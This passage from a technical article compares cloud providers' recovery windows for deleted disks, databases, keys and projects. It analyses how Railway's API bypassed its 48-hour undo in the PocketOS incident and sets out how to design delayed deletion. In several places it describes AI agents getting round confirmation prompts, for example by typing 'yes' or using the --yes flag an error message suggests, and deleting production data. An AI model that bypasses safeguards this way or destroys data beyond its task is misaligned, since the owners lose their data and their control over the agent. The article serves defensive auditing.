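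Seven days can also be too short for a large bucket. At the rate of about 10 million files an hour that Google Cloud gives, restoring a billion files takes roughly four days. The window has to cover the time to notice the deletion plus the time to restore:

window ≥ time to notice + time to restore

With a seven-day window, the owner of such a bucket has under three days to notice, which is less than some holiday weekends.

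When an owner restores a deleted bucket with Google's command-line tool, the bucket comes back empty, and the files have to be restored in a separate step. Someone unaware of this might conclude that the recovery had failed.

Azure also has soft delete for blobs, its term for stored files. Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion* warns that customers may have to configure soft delete before they can use it, so an auditor has to check the setting on each storage account.

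### Encryption keys

Encryption keys have the most consistent protection. AWS and Google both impose a waiting period before deleting a key, whether the request comes from the console or the API.

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) deletes a key after a waiting period, which is 30 days by default. The person or program scheduling the deletion can shorten it to seven. The key stops working during this period, but the owner can cancel the deletion and re-enable the key. Once the period ends, AWS cannot recover the key or any data that depends on it, except for a few special types of key.

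Disabling the key before it is deleted can help the owner discover who still needs it, though this may take a while. Many AWS services encrypt a disk or file with a second key, the data key, and need the KMS key only to decrypt the data key. A running system may work normally until it next has to decrypt the data key. AWS suggests setting an alarm for any attempt to use a key that is awaiting deletion. Without one, the only sign may be an application failing for no obvious reason.

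Google's Cloud KMS also waits 30 days by default before deleting a key. Customers choose the wait when they create the key, and an organisation can enforce a minimum. According to another Google Cloud page, the wait for an ordinary key can be 24 hours to 120 days, and nobody can change it after the key exists. This protects against an agent better than AWS's arrangement does, because whoever requests the deletion cannot choose how long it takes.

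Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives the default recovery window as 30 days in its main text but 24 hours in some sample code comments, so an auditor should check the setting on the key itself. Google also recommends disabling a key and watching the logs before scheduling its destruction. If a job runs once a quarter, the owner should wait until it has run successfully, which can take longer than the recovery window.

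Azure stores keys in Key Vault, which supports soft delete. In a forum answer, Microsoft mentions soft delete as one of the few ways to recover after a customer deletes a larger group of resources. As with blobs, the auditor needs to check how long the actual vault retains deleted keys and whether the agent could purge a key before that period ends.

### Whole projects, accounts and resource groups

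A single request can also delete the container that holds everything else. This container is a project on Google Cloud, a resource group on Azure, and often a separate account for each system on AWS. The three providers treat these deletions very differently.

Google keeps a deleted project for 30 days, and its owner can restore it without asking support. But Cloud Storage may delete the project's files after seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, and soft delete on a bucket doesn't help if the whole project is deleted. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a user called Arine describes restoring a project about two weeks after deleting it. Some resources returned, but the bucket holding a website's pictures did not.

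The owner of a restored project also has to reconnect its billing account by hand, and some services need up to 36 hours to recover. Google emails a deletion notice to the user who requested the deletion and to the company's listed technical contacts. If the requester was an agent using its own account and the company has listed no technical contacts, a person may never read the email.

The simplest precaution is a lien, which blocks a project's deletion until somebody removes it. Google automatically adds one to projects that contain its Oracle database service. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* explains that billing for these databases continues during the recovery period. Customers can stop the charges by deleting the databases first, but that deletion is permanent. Deleting the databases is therefore more dangerous than shutting down the project, even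 though it removes less, and an agent told to save money would have a reason to do it.

AWS lets customers reopen a closed account within 90 days. They must go through support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. According to AWS, no API request can close a standalone account. Its root user, the login with full control, must close it in the console.

Accounts within an AWS organisation are more exposed, because the company can close them from the command line. AWS lets a company close 10% of its accounts in any 30 days, or ten accounts if that is more, so the limit doesn't restrict a company with only eight.

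Azure's rule for resource groups is the harshest. Microsoft describes deleting a resource group as irreversible, and the caller needs only permission to delete groups. The deletion also removes the databases, disks and servers inside, even if an administrator has excluded those deletions from the caller's role. An auditor who checks only whether an agent has permission to delete databases would miss that it can delete them this way.

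*Deleted an Entired Resource Group lost VMs* (Dempsey, 2025) describes a technician who was assigned to delete one unused virtual machine but deleted its whole resource group, which also contained a production machine. In *Recover deleted resource Group* (2026), Marcus, who works for Microsoft, asked the same forum about recovering a deleted resource group that contained an important storage account.

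Some contents may survive the group's deletion if they have their own soft delete or backups, but it is unclear whether databases do. Boyini (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, told a customer that Azure SQL databases could not be recovered once their server had been deleted with the group. An AI-generated answer that Microsoft (2026) published on the same forum lists databases with backup retention among the things that might survive, but it carries a warning that it may be incorrect. It is safer to assume that databases don't survive. Azure will refuse to delete a group while it contains a lock or backup data, so a lock is worth adding before an agent has access.

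### The providers compared

The table covers deletions requested through the API with default settings. "Assume none" means an auditor should treat the deletion as final until the provider's documentation for that exact resource shows otherwise.

| Resource | Default recovery window | Who can shorten or skip it | What happens to backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AWS** | | | |
| Disk (EBS) | None; a Recycle Bin rule adds one | Anyone who can edit the rules or the relevant tags | Snapshots stay |
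| Database (RDS) | None; support may help for up to six days | The caller, by skipping the final snapshot | Manual snapshots stay; automated backups in the same Region go unless the caller keeps them |
| Files (S3) | None; versioning adds protection | Anyone who can delete versions or suspend versioning | Older versions stay if versioning was on |
| Key (KMS) | 30 days | The caller, down to seven days | Backups encrypted with the key become unreadable |
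| Account | 90 days, through support | Fixed by AWS, but unpaid bills prevent reopening | Backups in the account go after 90 days |
| **Google Cloud** | | | |
| Disk | Assume none | Not applicable | Check for snapshots before granting access |
| Database (Cloud SQL) | None; support may help for up to four days | The caller, unless a setting or policy requires a final backup | All go unless a setting keeps them |
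| Files (Cloud Storage) | 7 days | Holders of `storage.buckets.update`, for later deletions only | Copies in other projects stay |
| Key (Cloud KMS) | 30 days | Whoever creates the key, subject to the organisation's minimum | Backups encrypted with the key become unreadable |
| Project | 30 days, but perhaps only 7 for files | Anyone who can delete the contents separately first | Standard Cloud SQL backups in the project go with it |
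| **Azure** | | | |
| Disk | Assume none | Not applicable | Separate backups may survive |
| Database (Azure SQL) | Assume none if its server goes | Anyone who can delete the resource group | Assume they go with the server |
| Files (blobs) | Depends on the soft delete setting | Check who can change the setting | Check for copies in another group |
| Key (Key Vault) | Soft delete; check the period | Check who can purge keys | Backups encrypted with a purged key become unreadable |
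| Resource group | None | Anyone with permission to delete groups, unless a lock exists | The owner must remove backup data first |

### Smaller platforms

Agents often work on smaller platforms too, where the documentation can be very short. For example, Akamai's *Delete a volume*, in the API reference for its hosting service Linode, describes the deletion as destructive and adds that it "cannot be undone".

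The delete command needs only the volume's number. It requires the `volumes:read_write` scope, so a token with general write access to volumes can also destroy them. There is no recovery window, so the data survives only if the customer has a copy elsewhere. This is poor protection, but the documentation is clear enough that nobody who reads it will expect an undo.

Before an agent gets a token for Supabase or Neon, which specialise in databases, the auditor most needs to check whether backups survive if someone deletes the whole project. For Fly.io and DigitalOcean, which rent out servers and disks, the equivalent check is whether snapshots survive if someone deletes the disk. If the provider doesn't publish an answer, the auditor can ask support in writing or try it on a test project.

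### Why a key has a waiting period and a disk does not

AWS and Google both enforce a waiting period before they permanently delete a key. They usually allow a long one for a whole account or project, but little or none by default for a disk or database. Storage cost probably explains the difference, since a key takes up almost no space and a disk may hold terabytes. AWS charges full price for a volume in its Recycle Bin, and a customer who keeps three versions of an S3 file pays for all three.

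Soft delete costs the most for short-lived data. With a seven-day window, a customer whose application writes and deletes 100 GB a day would pay to store about 700 GB of deleted files at any time. Google advises customers to put temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, disabled soft delete on the buckets it manages and gave the extra charge as one reason. Its other reason was that its own system already kept deleted data for seven days, so customers could still recover it.

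But cost doesn't explain the whole pattern. Google and AWS sell much the same file storage with opposite defaults. AWS also keeps the contents of a closed account for up to 90 days and resumes charging for the remaining services only if the customer reopens it. Yet it doesn't keep a deleted disk for even an hour. Account closures are presumably much rarer than disk deletions, so the total cost of keeping their contents may still be small.

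The providers say they delay the deletion of keys because losing one can do serious harm. AWS calls deleting a key "destructive and potentially dangerous", and Google notes that it is generally irreversible. AWS gives the same reason for the wait of 3 to 180 days in its separate service for payment keys. This reason alone doesn't explain the wait, since deleting the only copy of a disk is also irreversible.

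Unlike a disk, a key may protect many disks and databases, along with their backups, and AWS keeps no record of how much data a customer has encrypted with it. The customer also usually has no copy of the key, but can take a snapshot of a disk.

Google's rules for destroying encryption keys suggest that it cares more about whether another copy can exist than about how much data is at risk. An ordinary key must wait at least 24 hours before destruction, but the minimum is zero for import-only keys, whose material the customer supplied and can supply again. An imported key can lock just as much data as any other, so if the amount of data were the main reason for the wait, both kinds should have the same minimum. A provider may likewise leave a disk unprotected because it expects the customer to have a snapshot, although many small teams don't have one.

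Whether customers already relied on immediate deletion probably matters as well. When AWS (2015) first let customers delete KMS keys, it included the waiting period. No existing scripts depended on immediate deletion, because customers had not been able to delete keys before. Disks had been deletable for years before AWS added a recycle bin for them in 2025, and a default window would have raised bills for customers who routinely delete disks. Google accepted that problem in 2024 when it turned on soft delete for existing buckets, so a provider can introduce a default window for bulky data if it accepts that some customers will be annoyed.

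### Auditing a small application

Suppose a company runs a booking application on AWS and wants an agent to maintain it. The application has an RDS database, an EBS volume with uploaded contracts and an S3 bucket with customers' photographs. An engineer created all three from the command line. The database has seven days of automated backups, no deletion protection and one manual snapshot, which is three weeks old. The volume has no snapshots, and the Region has no Recycle Bin rule. Versioning is off for the bucket, and the agent's credential can delete everything.

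| Deletion by the agent | Today | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The database, with no final snapshot and no retained backups | Final for the last three weeks of data | AWS rejects it while deletion protection is on; a nightly manual snapshot limits the loss to a day |
| The volume | Final | Reversible for 14 days through the Recycle Bin |
| A photograph in the bucket | Final | Reversible, unless the request names the version |

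One request can delete all seven days of the database's backups. This is the entry most likely to mislead, because the engineer can see those backups in the console and may reasonably think the data is safe. The snapshot from three weeks ago would survive, so the application could restart with old data, much as PocketOS did. AWS support might recover the rest within six days, but the audit still marks the loss of those three weeks of data as final because the company cannot restore them by itself.

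For the volume, the company creates a 14-day Recycle Bin rule covering every volume in the Region. The rule doesn't use tags, so nobody can exempt a volume by changing its tags. Each deleted volume will cost another two weeks' storage, which is little for an application that rarely deletes disks. The company still needs snapshots because the bin can't restore contracts that the agent overwrites.

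Versioning protects the photographs once the company turns it on, but it can't restore any deleted before then. Each replaced photograph adds to the storage bill, so the company adds a rule that removes old versions after 60 days, which limits the recovery window to that period.

The auditor then goes through the list again with the new safeguards included, checking whether the agent can turn off deletion protection, edit the Recycle Bin rule, delete snapshots or remove old versions. If it can, the deletions in the right-hand column need two requests instead of one. That would stop an agent that deletes something by accident, but it might not stop one that responds to an error message by looking for a way around it.

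If the database, volume and bucket use the same KMS key, an agent with permission to schedule the key's deletion could still make all the data and backups unreadable after seven days. The auditor adds the key to the list and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it while deletion is pending.

The result would differ for the same application on Google Cloud with default settings, where the company could recover the photographs for seven days. Deleting the database would be permanent without a final backup, and the auditor would assume the same for the disk. If the agent deleted the whole project, the company could restore most of it for 30 days but might lose the photographs after seven. A lien on the project and a copy of the bucket in another project would guard against that loss.

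The last step is to test recovery, because settings can be wrong and documentation out of date. The auditor creates a small test volume, database and bucket, deletes them with the agent's own credential and command-line tool, and tries to restore them. The test should include a file large enough to time, because the restore has to finish inside the window. It should also use a separate key, because a mistake with the production key would cause a real incident.

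## Why an API call can skip the undo in the dashboard

Until spring 2026, Railway's 48-hour undo applied to volumes deleted in the dashboard but not to those deleted through the API. Both kinds of request led Railway to erase the disk, but they went through different software first.

### Three places for a safeguard

A provider can put a safeguard in the client, in a coordinating layer or in the server that owns the resource and carries out the deletion. The client is the program that sends the request, such as a web page or a command-line tool. A coordinating layer collects changes, checks them and applies them in order. A caller can bypass the client's safeguards by using a different program, and the coordinating layer if the server also accepts direct requests, so only a safeguard in the server applies to every caller.

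Confirmation prompts are the most familiar client-side safeguard. Google Cloud's command-line tool prompts for confirmation before deleting a disk unless the command includes `--quiet`, and Azure's does so before deleting a resource group unless the command includes `--yes`. Terraform waits for someone to type "yes" unless the command includes `-auto-approve`, the option in Grigorev's timeline. DigitalOcean's tool has a `--force` flag that skips the prompt for deleting a volume. According to DigitalOcean's *doctl compute volume delete* (2026), that deletion is irreversible.

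These flags exist because an ordinary script can't answer a confirmation prompt. An agent that controls a terminal can type "yes", so an answered prompt does not prove that a person approved the action. Railway's command-line tool won't delete a volume if it has no terminal to show the prompt in, but its error message reads "Cannot prompt for confirmation in non-interactive mode. Use --yes to skip confirmation." This helps a programmer writing a script, but it also gives an agent trying to get past the error the flag it needs.

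Confirmation prompts catch some mistakes. Railway's tool looks up the volume and includes its name in the prompt, so a person who supplied the wrong identifier may notice. A direct API request contains only the identifier.

Railway has a stricter rule for the tool's `volume files delete` command, which removes a single file from a volume. The command won't run for an AI agent, though an agent that can open a shell on the running server could still delete the file that way. Railway documents no such block on deleting a whole volume. That seems backwards, although customers can now undo a volume deletion and may have no way to undo the deletion of one file.

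AWS's servers reject any request to delete an S3 bucket that still contains files, whichever program sends it. In one of Google's storage services, the server won't delete a volume that has snapshots unless the request sets an option called `force`, according to Google Cloud's *Class DeleteVolumeRequest (0.10.1)*. Nomad, a program that runs software across many servers, won't delete a volume that is in use, according to HashiCorp's *Command*. If Railway had applied a rule like Nomad's, the PocketOS agent would probably have had to detach the production volume before deleting it.

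That might only have added a step. An agent that has decided to delete a bucket can delete the files first, and AWS's command-line tool does both in one command, `aws s3 rb --force`. The command fails if the bucket has older versions of its files, because it doesn't remove those and AWS won't delete a bucket that still contains them. A refusal gives the caller an error and a reason to reconsider, but it can't restore anything if the caller goes ahead. Google's `force` option offers even less protection, because an agent can set it in the first request and never get the error.

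A server can also provide the undo itself. NetApp's storage systems keep a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. Because the storage system holds the queue, the delay applies whether the deletion request came from a dashboard or a script.

Cloud SQL has a client-side safeguard for final backups, which is the preselected option in Google's console, and a server-side one, which is a setting that forces a backup at every deletion.

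### Railway's routes to the same volume

In Railway's dashboard, changes to a volume are staged until the user reviews and deploys them. Deploying them commits a patch, Railway's term for a set of changes to one environment. The server checks that the user is allowed to access the environment. If a change is destructive, the user must also be an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor authentication, enter a code. The server then starts the process that leads to the deletion.

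Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, published a simplified version of the function that decides when to delete the volume. It starts with this condition:

`if (!delayDeletion || !user || !patchId)`

The exclamation mark means "not" and the two bars mean "or". If the condition holds, the function deletes the volume immediately. Written the other way round, with D for the delay flag, U for the user and P for the patch identifier, the rule is

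delayed deletion ⇔ D ∧ U ∧ P

Unless all three are present, the deletion is immediate and nobody can reverse it. A plausible reason for this design is that later steps use the patch identifier to notify administrators and the user's identity to record who requested the deletion. But the function could have returned an error instead, or delayed the deletion without sending the notice.

A direct `volumeDelete` request supplies only the volume's identifier. It doesn't belong to a patch, so it has no patch identifier to pass on. This suggests that the PocketOS request took the immediate branch of this function. However, Abdelwahab doesn't show the code that handled `volumeDelete`, and that code may have called the deletion routine without reaching the condition. The customer would lose the volume either way, but making delay the default in this function would help only if the request passed through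 it.

After the PocketOS deletion, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its system. Railway's staff replied that all volume deletions in the dashboard had a grace period, but the PocketOS request had called an operation without one. They did not establish which code ran.

The undo came with one operation, and `volumeDelete` was a different operation that removed the same disk. Describing this as a difference between the dashboard and the API is slightly misleading, because the dashboard uses the same API that customers can call, according to Railway's *Public API*. A program can also commit staged changes, and someone helping aharrell in *Fried-Rice* supplied the request that does it. A program that deleted a volume that way would presumably have received the 48-hour delay.

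Railway's own command-line tool also used `volumeDelete`. Version 4.5.5, released before Railway changed the API, asked for confirmation, and for a second-factor code if the user had set up two-factor authentication. It then sent the same request as the PocketOS agent, so even a careful user would presumably have had no recovery window. Abdelwahab's article on the PocketOS deletion lists the command-line tool among the places where Railway makes destructive actions easy to undo, but this can't have been true for volumes until the API changed.

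### The loss on 13 April and the repair

Another customer had already lost data this way. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer asked Railway to recover a production volume (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The database wouldn't start because two volumes were set to mount in the same directory. The customer tried to remove one with `volumeDelete` but deleted the wrong one. They don't mention an agent.

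A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions in the dashboard, for which Railway also emailed a restoration link. The employee quoted a warning from Railway's API documentation that the call would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

Railway's support staff therefore knew about the difference before the PocketOS incident, and this employee treated it as documented behaviour. The warning was accurate, but a customer who had used the dashboard's undo had little reason to look for it. The employee didn't mention the off-site disaster backups that Abdelwahab later said Railway keeps for every customer, and the thread doesn't show whether anyone checked those backups for antjanlaban's data.

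After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed `volumeDelete` so that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, like those deleted in the dashboard. Railway announced the change in *Changelog #0288* in May 2026. Because the change was on the server, customers didn't have to update their scripts or command-line tools.

Railway hasn't said whether both routes now share one delay or `volumeDelete` has its own copy. A shared delay is safer, because a programmer who adds another route later could forget to copy the delay.

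Deleting the environment that contains a volume is one such route. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment* (2025), ebuka101 asked Railway to restore a production environment that an engineer had deleted by accident. Railway replied that the deletion was final. The customer cited Abdelwahab's article on the 48-hour grace period, and Railway answered that the article did not cover deleting an individual environment. That was correct, but it meant that Railway could restore a project or a volume but not the environment between them.

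It is unclear whether Railway has closed this gap. Abdelwahab wrote after the PocketOS deletion that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours", but the changelog mentions only volumes. Version 5.7.0 of the command-line tool has a request called `ProjectScheduleDelete` for projects but `EnvironmentDelete` for environments. Names are weak evidence of what a server does, so customers should treat environment deletion as final until a test shows otherwise.

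| Route | Check before deletion | Undo before the 2026 change | Undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, through staged changes in the dashboard | Review, administrator role and second factor if set up | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Volume, through the command-line tool | Prompt, and second factor for signed-in users who have one | None, judging by the request it sent | 48 hours |
| Volume, through a direct `volumeDelete` request | Valid token | None | 48 hours |
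| Whole environment | Not described in the thread | None | Not confirmed |
| Whole project, in the dashboard | Confirmation | 48 hours | 48 hours |

### Who needs the data to disappear at once

Customers and providers have several reasons to want immediate deletion, but what they usually need quickly is a reply, a lower bill or a name they can reuse, rather than the destruction of the data.

Abdelwahab attributes the old behaviour to automated pipelines, the scripts that test and release software. They relied on an operation running whenever an authenticated program called it. A confirmation prompt would break a pipeline because nobody is there to answer. Delaying the deletion doesn't have to break it, since the server can accept the request immediately and destroy the data two days later.

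The API's reply has to describe what happened. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's API and command-line tool both returned success while the volume stayed in the list. Railway's automated support explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window. The customer had retried the deletion several times and suggested that a message such as "queued for deletion" would have ended the investigation at the first attempt. A script that waits for a volume to disappear from the list might wait for two days.

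Compatibility is a related argument, because customers' programs expect an operation to behave in a certain way. Railway calls its schema, the formal list of operations and their inputs, "the contract". The delay did not change that contract, since `volumeDelete` still takes a volume identifier and returns `true`. The operation's effect did change, which confused meirelon, but confusion about a surviving volume is much easier to fix than the loss of one. Railway could have kept the old operation unchanged and added a safer one. That would have protected new programs, but an agent that had learned the old request from existing code could still have deleted a volume immediately.

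Test systems make a stronger case. They create resources, use them for minutes and delete them, so deleted copies accumulate throughout the window:

volumes waiting = deletions per hour × hours in the window

A pipeline that deletes one volume an hour would have 48 waiting for permanent deletion at any time, which becomes a problem if the provider counts them towards a limit. In *volume limit applied on 10 volumes daad0650*, ddsna reached Railway's limit of ten volumes because recently deleted ones still counted. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, from May 2026, an anonymous user couldn't redeploy a service because its old volume was still taking up space, and Railway replied that customers couldn't force the deletion.

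Both users needed space in their quota, which Railway could have released when it accepted the request, without destroying the old data. Railway would then have to pay to store the deleted data, and a customer could abuse the rule by repeatedly filling and deleting volumes to store far more than the plan allows. Immediate purges may be reasonable for pipelines that delete large volumes all day, if somebody marks the resources as disposable when creating them. If the caller can choose an immediate purge at the time of deletion, an agent can purge a production volume.

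Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait before deleted projects are permanently removed, along with a button to skip the wait. The button is convenient for a person clearing out old work, but an agent with access to the same function could remove the undo with a second request.

Customers also delete resources to stop paying for them. Akamai stops billing for a volume when the customer deletes it, and so does DigitalOcean, according to its *How to Detach and Delete Volumes*. A provider can stop charging immediately and still keep the data for a while at its own expense, which is tiny for small volumes. Meirelon's volume held about 116 MB and cost roughly $0.02 a month, so two more days would cost about a tenth of a cent. At the same rate, a terabyte would cost around $11 for two days, which a provider might reasonably pass on to the customer.

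Some programs delete a resource and immediately create another with the same name. Terraform does this when it can't change an existing resource in place, and it fails if the deleted resource still has the name. The server can avoid the conflict by renaming the deleted resource. NetApp's example of a volume in its recovery queue is named `vol1_1234`, which suggests that its system adds a number and frees the original name. Railway also changes the names in the records it keeps after destroying a volume, and could do so at the start of the undo window. Renaming makes it a little harder to restore the resource, because another may have taken its old name.

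Legal duties to erase data can require a permanent purge, but rarely within minutes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay" when a person makes a valid request, and normally gives them a month to report what they have done. A 48-hour undo window fits within that month. Deleting a volume is also poorly suited to most requests, since they concern one person's records and the volume holds everybody's. A contract or court may set a shorter deadline, or a company may discover that it is storing something it must not possess. For those cases, a provider can offer a separate purge operation that ordinary tokens cannot call.

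### Testing each route

A customer can find a gap like Railway's by deleting identical disposable resources through different routes and trying to restore each one. The routes should include the dashboard, the command-line tool, a direct API request, Terraform, any MCP server the agent uses, and deleting the container that holds the resource.

Each way of deleting a resource needs its own undo. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026), a Railway customer described trying to delete one volume through the API, the dashboard and the command-line tool, among other methods. Railway's automated support replied that one of the attempts had taken effect and that the volume would disappear after its 48-hour window. Because every attempt targeted the same volume, the customer couldn't tell which one had worked or whether the others would also have given a 48-hour window.

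The test has five steps:

1. Create a separate test project with one volume for each route, and put a file with known contents on every volume. Railway's automated support says that the window applies to volumes that hold data, so an empty volume could give a misleading result.
2. Put one of the volumes in an environment of its own, to be deleted along with that environment.
3. Delete each volume through its assigned route, using the agent's credential wherever the agent could take that route. Record the time and the server's reply.
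4. Restore each volume using only the method that the provider offers to customers.
5. Open the file on each restored volume and compare its contents with the original.

Problems can arise at the fourth step even when the data still exists. On Railway, an administrator restores a deleted volume through an emailed link. Railway's automated support explained in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* that a deleted volume is effectively frozen, so attaching it to another service won't recover the data. Meirelon also found that the dashboard didn't display volumes without a service. If the link goes to an administrator who has left the company, 48 hours may pass before anyone finds another way to restore the volume.

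A successful reply or a volume that remains in the list isn't enough to pass the test, because neither proves that the customer can get the data back. The documentation can't replace the test either, because it can be wrong. In August 2026, three months after the change, Railway's API documentation still said that `volumeDelete` would permanently delete the volume. That mistake was harmless because it made customers more careful than necessary, but the next one may lead them to rely on an undo that a particular route doesn't have.

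If the file can't be restored after being deleted through one route, the agent should not have access to that route until the provider fixes it. The customer should repeat the test when the provider changes its API or the agent gets a new tool, since either could add an untested route.

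## How to build a delayed delete into an API

With a delayed delete, the server answers the request immediately but purges the resource only after a fixed time, and only if nobody cancels. Every method of deleting a resource has to impose the same delay, or the API will have the same kind of gap as Railway's.

### Active, pending, restored or purged

A resource with a delayed delete moves between four states.

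| State | What the server keeps | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The live data | A delete request makes it pending |
| Pending deletion | The data, the time of deletion and the time of the purge | Somebody restores it, or the server purges it when the time comes |
| Restored | The live data and a record of the cancelled deletion | The same as for an active resource |
| Purged | At most a record that the resource existed | Nothing |

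No request takes a resource directly from active to purged. A second delete request for a resource already pending deletion should change nothing. Callers often repeat a request when the reply is unclear, and an agent may do so within a second. If the server purged the resource on a repeated request, a retry could permanently delete the data.

The server should purge a resource only when three conditions hold:

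purge ⇔ pending ∧ now ≥ purge time ∧ not in use

The last condition protects a resource that somebody has started using again without cancelling its deletion. The server should check all three conditions and mark the resource as "purging" in a single database update. Otherwise, it might accept a restore request while it is already erasing the disk.

### Railway's workflow, step by step

Abdelwahab published simplified code for Railway's delayed deletion of volumes. The code runs on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each step of a long job. If the server restarts during the 48-hour wait, a Temporal workflow can resume where it stopped, while a program that slept for 48 hours would lose the pending deletion.

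Once Railway's server has chosen a delayed deletion, the workflow does the following:

1. It records the volume and the user who requested the deletion, so that staff can find the job later.
2. It adds 48 hours to the current time and writes the result in the volume's `deletedAt` field.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It starts listening for a signal, Temporal's term for a message sent to a running workflow.
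5. It waits until a signal ends the delay or the 48 hours run out.
6. If the signal is `CANCEL_DELETION`, it clears `deletedAt`, restores the volume and stops.
7. Otherwise, it starts a second workflow, which detaches the volume from running services, destroys it on the host machine and cleans up Railway's records.

If a step fails, the workflow clears `deletedAt` and reports the error. If the notification step fails, for example, the customer is left with an unwanted volume, which is much better than purging it without notifying anyone.

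The published code also clears `deletedAt` when the failure comes after the destruction has begun. If the host erased the disk and the update to Railway's records then failed, the records would show a live volume with no data behind it. Railway's full code may handle this case. A new design can avoid the problem by leaving the resource in the purging state and retrying until the clean-up finishes.

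The wait also ends if a signal carries any new instruction, and every instruction except `CANCEL_DELETION` leads to the purge. This makes it easy to build a button that skips the delay, but anyone who can send signals to the workflow can also destroy the volume immediately. Permission to send signals therefore needs as much protection as permission to purge.

A smaller service can do this without a workflow engine by storing the purge time in its database and running an hourly job that purges whatever has expired. If the job breaks, the data stays longer than promised, which may eventually become a privacy problem but doesn't lose any data. AWS doesn't guarantee an exact deletion time either. Its Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and API keys, carries out the final deletion as a low-priority background task after the window ends, according to AWS's *DeleteSecret*.

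### Google's design rules

Railway designed its workflow for one kind of resource. Google publishes general rules for its APIs as numbered documents called AIPs, and AIP-164 covers soft delete. Under these rules from Google Cloud, a service that supports undelete must only mark the resource as deleted when it receives a delete request. It should then return the updated resource, with fields for the deletion time and the purge time. For an imaginary volume, the reply might contain:

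`state: DELETED, delete_time: 2026-04-24T17:00Z, purge_time: 2026-05-24T17:00Z`

A caller can see from this that the data still exists and how long it will be kept. Railway's `volumeDelete` returns only `true`, so meirelon couldn't tell from the response why the deleted volume was still in the list.

Under AIP-164, lists omit deleted resources unless the caller asks for them, but requesting a deleted resource by name still returns it. A script that lists volumes after deleting one will find it gone, as expected, and a person can still look up what happened to it.

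A separate method, Undelete, restores a deleted resource and needs only the resource's name. If the resource isn't deleted, the server returns an error. Because Undelete is an ordinary API request, a customer can write a program that tests it every night, which would be harder if the only way to restore a resource were a link emailed to an administrator.

Repeating a delete request does not shorten the delay before permanent deletion. The repeated request returns "not found", or succeeds without doing anything if the caller has specified that a missing resource is acceptable.

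On 28 April 2026, Google added a method called Expunge, which destroys a resource immediately. Services that offer it must require a separate permission, so a token that can delete a resource can't automatically expunge it. But Expunge may also act on an active resource, which lets a caller with that permission skip the pending state. A stricter version would accept only resources that had been pending for, say, an hour, so that the administrators would receive the deletion notice before anyone could expunge the resource.

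AIP-164 doesn't require Google APIs to offer undelete, so customers have to check whether each service can restore deleted resources.

### How long the window should be

The delay before permanent deletion has to last until somebody notices the deletion and asks for the data back. It doesn't need to cover the time the restore takes if the request stops the countdown, as in Railway's workflow.

A simple model shows how the length affects the risk. Assume that the time until somebody notices follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so that a deletion nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light in each following hour. The chance that a window of length *W* ends first is

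P(missed) = e^(−*W*/*m*)

The table uses this formula and adds the cost of keeping a 500 GB volume at $0.08 per GB-month, with 730 hours in a month. All these inputs are illustrative assumptions.

| Window | Missed if *m* = 12 hours | Missed if *m* = 24 hours | Storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13.5% | 36.8% | $1.32 |
| 48 hours | 1.8% | 13.5% | $2.63 |
| 72 hours | 0.2% | 5.0% | $3.95 |
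| 7 days | Below 0.1% | 0.1% | $9.21 |

In this model, halving the time it takes to notice a deletion reduces the risk by the same amount as doubling the window, and it needs no extra storage. A provider that clearly notifies customers of a deletion can therefore protect them better with a two-day window than one that sends no notice can with a three-day window.

The model doesn't account for weekends or holidays, though. If an agent deletes a resource at 17:00 on Friday and somebody notices at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours have passed, and a 48-hour window closed 16 hours earlier. If Monday is a holiday, 88 hours will have passed by 09:00 on Tuesday. A four-day window would cover both cases.

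The model also overstates how much longer windows help with rarely used data. Suppose people notice 90% of mistaken deletions within hours, but notice the other 10%, which affect data for a monthly report, at a random point in the next 30 days. A 48-hour window then misses 9.3% of all mistakes, and a seven-day window still misses 7.7%. For the monthly data, a notice to the right person or an isolated backup would help much more than extending the window by five days.

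The share of deletions that are mistakes strongly affects whether a longer window is worth its cost. If one in a thousand is a mistake and *m* is 24 hours, keeping every deleted 500 GB volume for 48 hours costs about $2,630 per mistake and rescues the data 86% of the time. That is worthwhile if losing a volume costs more than roughly $3,000. Extending the window from 48 hours to seven days is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about $49,000.

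A company's main production database could easily be valuable enough to justify a delay of several days before deletion, while a test database almost never is. This favours a default of at least several days, with a shorter window for resources that somebody marks as disposable when creating them. Customers should be able to lengthen the window freely, but shortening it should affect only later deletions, so that nobody can remove the protection from data already awaiting deletion.

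### What happens during the wait

Stopping a service as soon as someone deletes it causes an outage, but also makes a mistaken deletion obvious while there is still time to undo it. If an application kept running until the purge, its owner might not notice the deletion until the data was gone. Secrets Manager does not return a secret that is pending deletion, and Google Cloud suspends a deleted project at the start of its recovery period.

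The data may then be safe while the business is unable to operate. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, says that people may find an hour without email unacceptable but put up with a four-day wait to recover a mailbox. A car rental company with customers at the counter needs its live database back much sooner than four days. Even with a working undo, PocketOS would have had an outage on 24 April, though it might have lasted only until an administrator opened the restoration link.

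Failed attempts to use a resource that is pending deletion are a good sign that the deletion was a mistake. AWS lets customers set an alarm for attempts to read a secret that is pending deletion. A provider could send the alert itself, since a customer who didn't expect the deletion probably hasn't set an alarm for it.

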